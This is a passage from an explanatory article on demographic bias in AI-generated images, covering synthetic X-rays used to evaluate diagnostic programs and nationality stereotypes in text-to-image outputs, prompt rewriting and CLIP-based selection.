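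For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues compare models on the same group but advise against ranking groups by their distances. The withheld groups scored about 13% better than the well-represented ones. This may only be because the real images of a small group resemble one another more, which makes them easier to imitate.

### The same proportions with different test results

Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic X-rays to test a diagnostic program. Each generator's set of images matched the real test set in size and demographic mix, so the proportions of groups could not explain differences in the results. One measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with disease that the program classified as showing no finding. This rate differed from the rate on real images by 23.5 percentage points for RoentGen-v2's images and by 9.7 points for CompDiff's, which is still a large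 error for a medical test.

Synthetic images were more useful for groups with very few real ones. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the program's AUROC, a score for how well it separates patients with and without a disease (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They measured the error of each estimate against the score on a larger set of real images. For the nine rarest combinations, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff's images and 0.074 with a small real set of 6 to 47 images per combination. For the nine most common, the real set did better, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038. The results come from one diagnostic program and may not hold for others.

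### How a group's name changes the picture

Selecting images only by a demographic attribute keeps each group's portrayal as the model generated it, including any stereotyped clothes or poor surroundings. Naming the group in the prompt can improve or worsen the portrayal.

Including demographics in the prompt can reduce image quality. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, a version of the X-ray generator trained with demographics in the prompt had an FID of 94.5, while one trained without them had an FID of 70.9 (lower is better). The second version produced the requested sex only about half the time, as expected by chance. CompDiff's conditioner provided control over demographics with an FID of 71.6, but adding it requires retraining the model.

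Naming a group in a prompt can also affect the clothing in the picture. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with prompts that named 206 nationalities. The prompts described people cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed traditional clothing. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia.

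Many people wear traditional clothing, so showing it isn't always a stereotype, and Alsudais did not compare the pictures with data on how people dress. The sports pictures are stronger evidence of stereotyping, because 15.9% of them showed someone jogging or playing soccer in unsuitable clothes, such as traditional dress or a suit. Gemini, the newer model, showed traditional clothing less often than DALL·E 3 (25.7% vs. 31.1%) but unsuitable sports clothing more often (18.2% vs. 13.6%).

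Some of the stereotyping began before the image model received the prompt. When OpenAI's software rewrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, it added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" to a request for a Saudi couple cooking at home. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that produced pictures with traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of the others. A user can limit such additions by specifying the clothes. Jiang and colleagues, for example, requested "professional attire" for every group in their headshot prompts.

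Selecting pictures by how well they match the prompt can make this kind of stereotype more common. Alsudais had CLIP, ALIGN (a similar model) and GPT-4.1 mini rate how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional clothing scored higher on average when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the country's name was left out. Software that kept the highest-scoring pictures of Saudi joggers would therefore tend to select those in traditional dress.

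Judging a portrayal can also require local knowledge. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from eight communities evaluated generated pictures of their own cultures. Pictures requested of Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed rural places and poorer people. In the Swiss group, only the Swiss German member consistently marked down pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss. An annotator who only counted Ugandan or Swiss people would have missed both faults.

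Telling a model to avoid stereotypes can help, but it may also remove variety. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, all 20 laptops that Flux.2 Pro generated "for women" were rose gold. In a further test on cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between demographic groups by an average of 30.9% across three models.

Flux.2 Pro's pictures also became more varied within each group, with a measure of uniformity falling by 5.5%, but the same measure rose by 9.9% for GPT Image 1 and 19.3% for Qwen-Image. GPT Image 1's cars for men and for women looked more alike mainly because it drew almost the same car every time. The changes in uniformity were not statistically significant overall, so they are weaker evidence than the reduced differences between groups.
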